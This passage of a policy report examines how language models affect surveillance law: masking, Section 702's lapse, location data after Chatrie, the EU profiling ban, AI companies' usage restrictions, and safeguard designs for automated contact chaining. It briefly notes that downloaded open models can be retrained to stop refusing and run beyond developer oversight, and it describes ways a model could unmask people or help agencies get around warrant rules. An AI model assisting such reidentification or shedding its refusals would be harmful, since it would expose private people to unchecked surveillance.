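Masking replaces an American's name in an intelligence report with a label such as "USP1". An analyst must request the name from the agency that wrote the report, which decides whether to release it and keeps a record. But if the report says that USP1 is the sister of a suspected car thief and rents out a cottage, a model with access to other files may identify her as Beth without anyone requesting her name. This risk is well supported, because Lermen and colleagues' agent apparently identified several scientists from anonymised interviews.

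Logging helps less here because there is no request to log, and a model can reveal enough to identify Beth without printing her name. Before sending out a report, an agency could have a model try to identify the people in it, then remove the details that identified them. Removing those details would make the reports less informative, and the agency would have to repeat the process as models improved.

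Retention rules generally require agencies to delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence purpose. Analysts have never had time to justify keeping most of it. A model could draft a million justifications a year, but an official who spent 2,000 hours a year only signing them would have about seven seconds for each. Just Security also expects analysts to keep more information, hoping a model will find something in it later. Logs and citations wouldn't solve this, but Congress could limit the number of extensions or require deletion without exceptions.

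Source citation addresses a different problem, whether the model's claims are true. Intelligence directives require finished reports to cite their sources so that readers can check them. Just Security questions whether LLMs can comply, because their answers come from statistical patterns in their training data and can change when an analyst repeats the question. That objection is strong when a model answers from memory, but weaker when software gives it particular documents and stores the passage behind each claim. Just Security acknowledges this technique but calls its effectiveness in intelligence work unproven. An accurate citation can also mislead, since a genuine post by the wrong Faz would look like good evidence against Farah.

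These are predictions about how models could defeat the rules, from a writer who supports tighter surveillance law. Just Security cites no case in which an LLM has done so. Such a case might not be public, because any surveillance court analysis of AI in Section 702 programs is classified, and the government has not disclosed whether it has adopted technical protections.

### Section 702 after the lapse

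Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. Its renewal had lost Democratic support after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. But the surveillance continued, because the surveillance court had reportedly approved the program for a year in March and the law lets existing orders run until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center says the approval runs through March 17, 2027.

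After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 required no such orders, and the agencies could hardly obtain 350,000 of them a year. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 material, according to Michigan Public (2026). That figure shows how much the agencies use the program, but not how much they could have learned in other ways or how often they needed to search for Americans.

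By mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to add a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to finish before the new Congress arrived, because otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702". One bill, H.R. 8035, would renew the law unchanged, while another, S. 3893, would require a warrant to search for Americans' messages and narrow the range of companies that have to cooperate.

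A warrant rule could fail in the same way as the existing search limits. The Congressional Research Service describes the option as requiring a warrant for searches that use "U.S. person terms". If the final law uses that wording, an analyst might avoid the warrant by asking a general question and letting the model find Beth. To prevent this, the law would have to cover any method of retrieving an American's messages.

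Letting Section 702 expire could also shift surveillance to weaker rules. Executive Order 12333 lets agencies collect communications overseas in bulk, without choosing targets or being supervised by a court. Under one such program, the NSA stored nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas for 30 days. The FBI has no specific rules for searching this data for information about Americans, only a general requirement that searches have a "valid purpose". In June 2026 two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to make up for the loss of Section 702.

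### Location records and data brokers

The Supreme Court has been moving the other way on phone location. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a person's location records. On June 29, 2026, it extended this protection to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*.

*Chatrie* began with a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres in the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied the records without names. Officers narrowed the list, received two hours of movements for the phones that remained, and narrowed it again. Google then identified three people, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

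The Court held, six to three, that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. It left a lower court to decide whether this unusual warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the ruling won't help Chatrie, since courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. Google moved its location records onto users' phones in 2025 and says it can no longer answer such requests, but many other apps still collect location data.

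A search like this treats being in the same place as a link, and it can sweep in everyone at a church or a protest. The Court did not say how much evidence police need about each person in the area. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, describe two possible standards. Courts could require probable cause that everyone there committed the crime, which would rule out most of these warrants. Or they could accept that everyone was either a suspect or a witness, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested during argument. Laperruque and Ringrose warn that the looser standard could permit "surveillance by association" when a crime happens at a protest.

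The ruling protects people on a phone-call chain much less. The Court declined to treat location records like other business records, but it distinguished them from "telephone numbers and bank records", so *Smith v. Maryland* still leaves the numbers a person dials unprotected. Laperruque and Ringrose do expect the reasoning to extend to other sensitive data that people store with companies without really wanting the companies to look at it. Private messages, calendars and photographs could qualify, and an LLM could find links in all of them.

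Agencies also buy data they might need a warrant to demand. They argue that *Carpenter* covers only records the government compels a company to produce. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the military has bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. ICE has argued that buying location data raises no constitutional problem if the data is tied to advertising codes instead of phone numbers, although those codes can be traced to individuals.

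In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch recounts Jake Laperruque's comparison of these purchases to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. The comparison isn't exact, because app users, unlike tenants, may have accepted terms that allow the sale. But *Chatrie* weakens that objection, because Google's users had switched on location tracking and the Court still refused to treat this as giving up their privacy.

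A court may take years to settle the question, since purchases are secret and people rarely learn that they have grounds to sue. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban many of the purchases, passed the House in 2024 but never got a vote in the Senate. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill with similar aims, is pending. Meanwhile, a 2024 policy lets each agency judge the sensitivity of the data it buys. In June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew President Biden's rules on AI in national security. The replacement requires agencies to respect privacy law but doesn't explain how they should ensure that they do.

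### Europe's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their behaviour or movements.

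The ban has an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Suppose a witness saw Carl deliver a stolen car. Detectives could use AI to sort through his calls, since they already have a fact that connects him to the crime.

Beth's case is different because the label-propagation formula gave her a score of 0.29 purely on the basis of whom she had been in touch with. The ban very probably covers police using that score to predict whether she would steal cars. Her call to Adam is an objective and verifiable fact, but nothing links it directly to a theft. Calling the score "network analysis" should make no difference, because the computer still evaluates Beth from her personal data.

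The wording leaves ways around the ban. The ban covers predictions that someone will commit a crime, so a police force might argue that it was only looking for participants in a past theft. It also covers only systems that rely "solely" on profiling, so a force could add an officer's signature and say that a person had made the assessment. The Act's preamble says people should not be judged on predictions without reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts, which counts against a 20-second check like the one the Israeli officers described. But the ban itself sets no minimum standard for the officer's check.

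The ban does not cover predicting victims either. Chicago's first list ranked people by their risk of being killed, so a European police force could probably create one like it. The force's legal position would be much weaker if officers then searched the list for suspects, as Chicago's seem to have done. The Act does not apply at all to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an equivalent of SKYNET.

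### What AI companies can refuse

AI companies can limit surveillance through their usage policies and contracts, and by closing accounts. The main test so far has been Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using its model Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused in February, and in March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

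Anthropic sued under two laws, with opposite results. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion, finding that the Pentagon had ample grounds to see a security risk. Both rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settled what surveillance it may carry out with AI.

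The Pentagon's chief technology officer said Anthropic's restriction was unnecessary because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. One can also reasonably argue that elected officials and courts should decide such questions instead of a company. But the two sides may mean different things by surveillance. Just Security points out that the government does not count bought data or incidental collection as mass domestic surveillance. Under that definition, an agency could have a model build profiles of millions of Americans from data brokers' records and call it lawful use.

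The same ambiguity affects companies that reached agreements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Pentagon had accepted a ban on domestic mass surveillance and that the ban was in their contract, according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026). How much the ban protects anyone depends on whether it covers purchased data. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, so an agency can ask another supplier if one refuses a task.

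Account bans work only while the model runs on the company's computers, where the company can see requests and cut off the user. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without an internet connection and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Its developer can't see what the user asks or switch the copy off. This is why Anthropic's ban on the consultant in Mali did not shut down Lakana 360.

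But a local model still needs data. A phone company that refuses to hand over call records without a court order can stop the chaining no matter which model is used. In that respect, rules about access to data cover more cases than rules about AI.

### Designs for an AI system that follows contacts

Most safeguards for automated chaining are older ideas that would need updating. Researchers and auditors have tested parts of them, but no published trial has combined them in a system where an LLM finds the links.

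| Design | What has been tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| A source for every link | General methods for making models cite documents | Whether it reduces false suspicion in real investigations |
| A cap on hops | The NSA's two-hop limit, which still let in millions of numbers | A hop limit on links that a model infers |
| A cap on people examined | No published trial | Whether it stops runaway chains without losing important suspects |
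| Expiry of inferred links | Expiry of police gang records | Whether a model simply infers the link again |
| Independent corroboration before action | New York's two-source rule, with poor results | Whether it catches a model's mistakes |

A useful source record would contain the exact passage or call behind a link and its date. It would also show whether the source states the relationship or the model inferred it, and how the program decided whose account it was. If the police learned that Faz is not Farah, they could use these records to find and delete everything that depended on the mistake. With better records of where each second-hop request came from, the NSA might likewise have been able to keep some of the call data it deleted in 2018, once somebody had identified the wrong numbers.

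A cap on hops is not enough by itself. The NSA's 14 orders in 2018 still produced 19 million phone numbers, whereas a cap of 5,000 people per order would have limited the total to 70,000. The cap on people should cover the whole investigation, because otherwise an AI agent could treat each person it finds as a new seed and restart the count. Investigators would need a way to ask a judge for a higher cap, since a fixed number will sometimes be too low.

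*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* tested a related design that combines the paper's rule for stopping at hubs with encryption that hides the identities of people on the chain. The method ran fast enough in experiments to be practical, but the experiments did not show whether detectives using it would solve as many cases.

Expiry is harder to apply to links that a model infers. If the police delete the link between Adam and Farah but keep the posts it came from, the model can infer the link again the next day and date it as new. To prevent this, the posts would have to expire too, along with any dossier that repeats the claim.

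Corroboration works only if the second source is independent. In the earlier example with three steps, each right 90 percent of the time, about 27 of every 100 links were wrong. If a second check accepts 90 percent of the true links and 10 percent of the false ones, about 66 true links and three false ones remain, so 96 percent of the remaining links are correct. But if the second check is another model reading the same misleading post, it might accept 80 percent of the false links. About 22 false links would then remain, and only 75 percent of the remaining links would be correct.

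New York's copied forms showed how easily a two-source rule can become a formality. Software could make this less likely by counting two claims as one source if they trace back to the same post or the same officer. It could also hide a name from patrol officers until a detective had recorded evidence from another source. Until then, Beth's name would stay with the detective who knows that she is Adam's sister.
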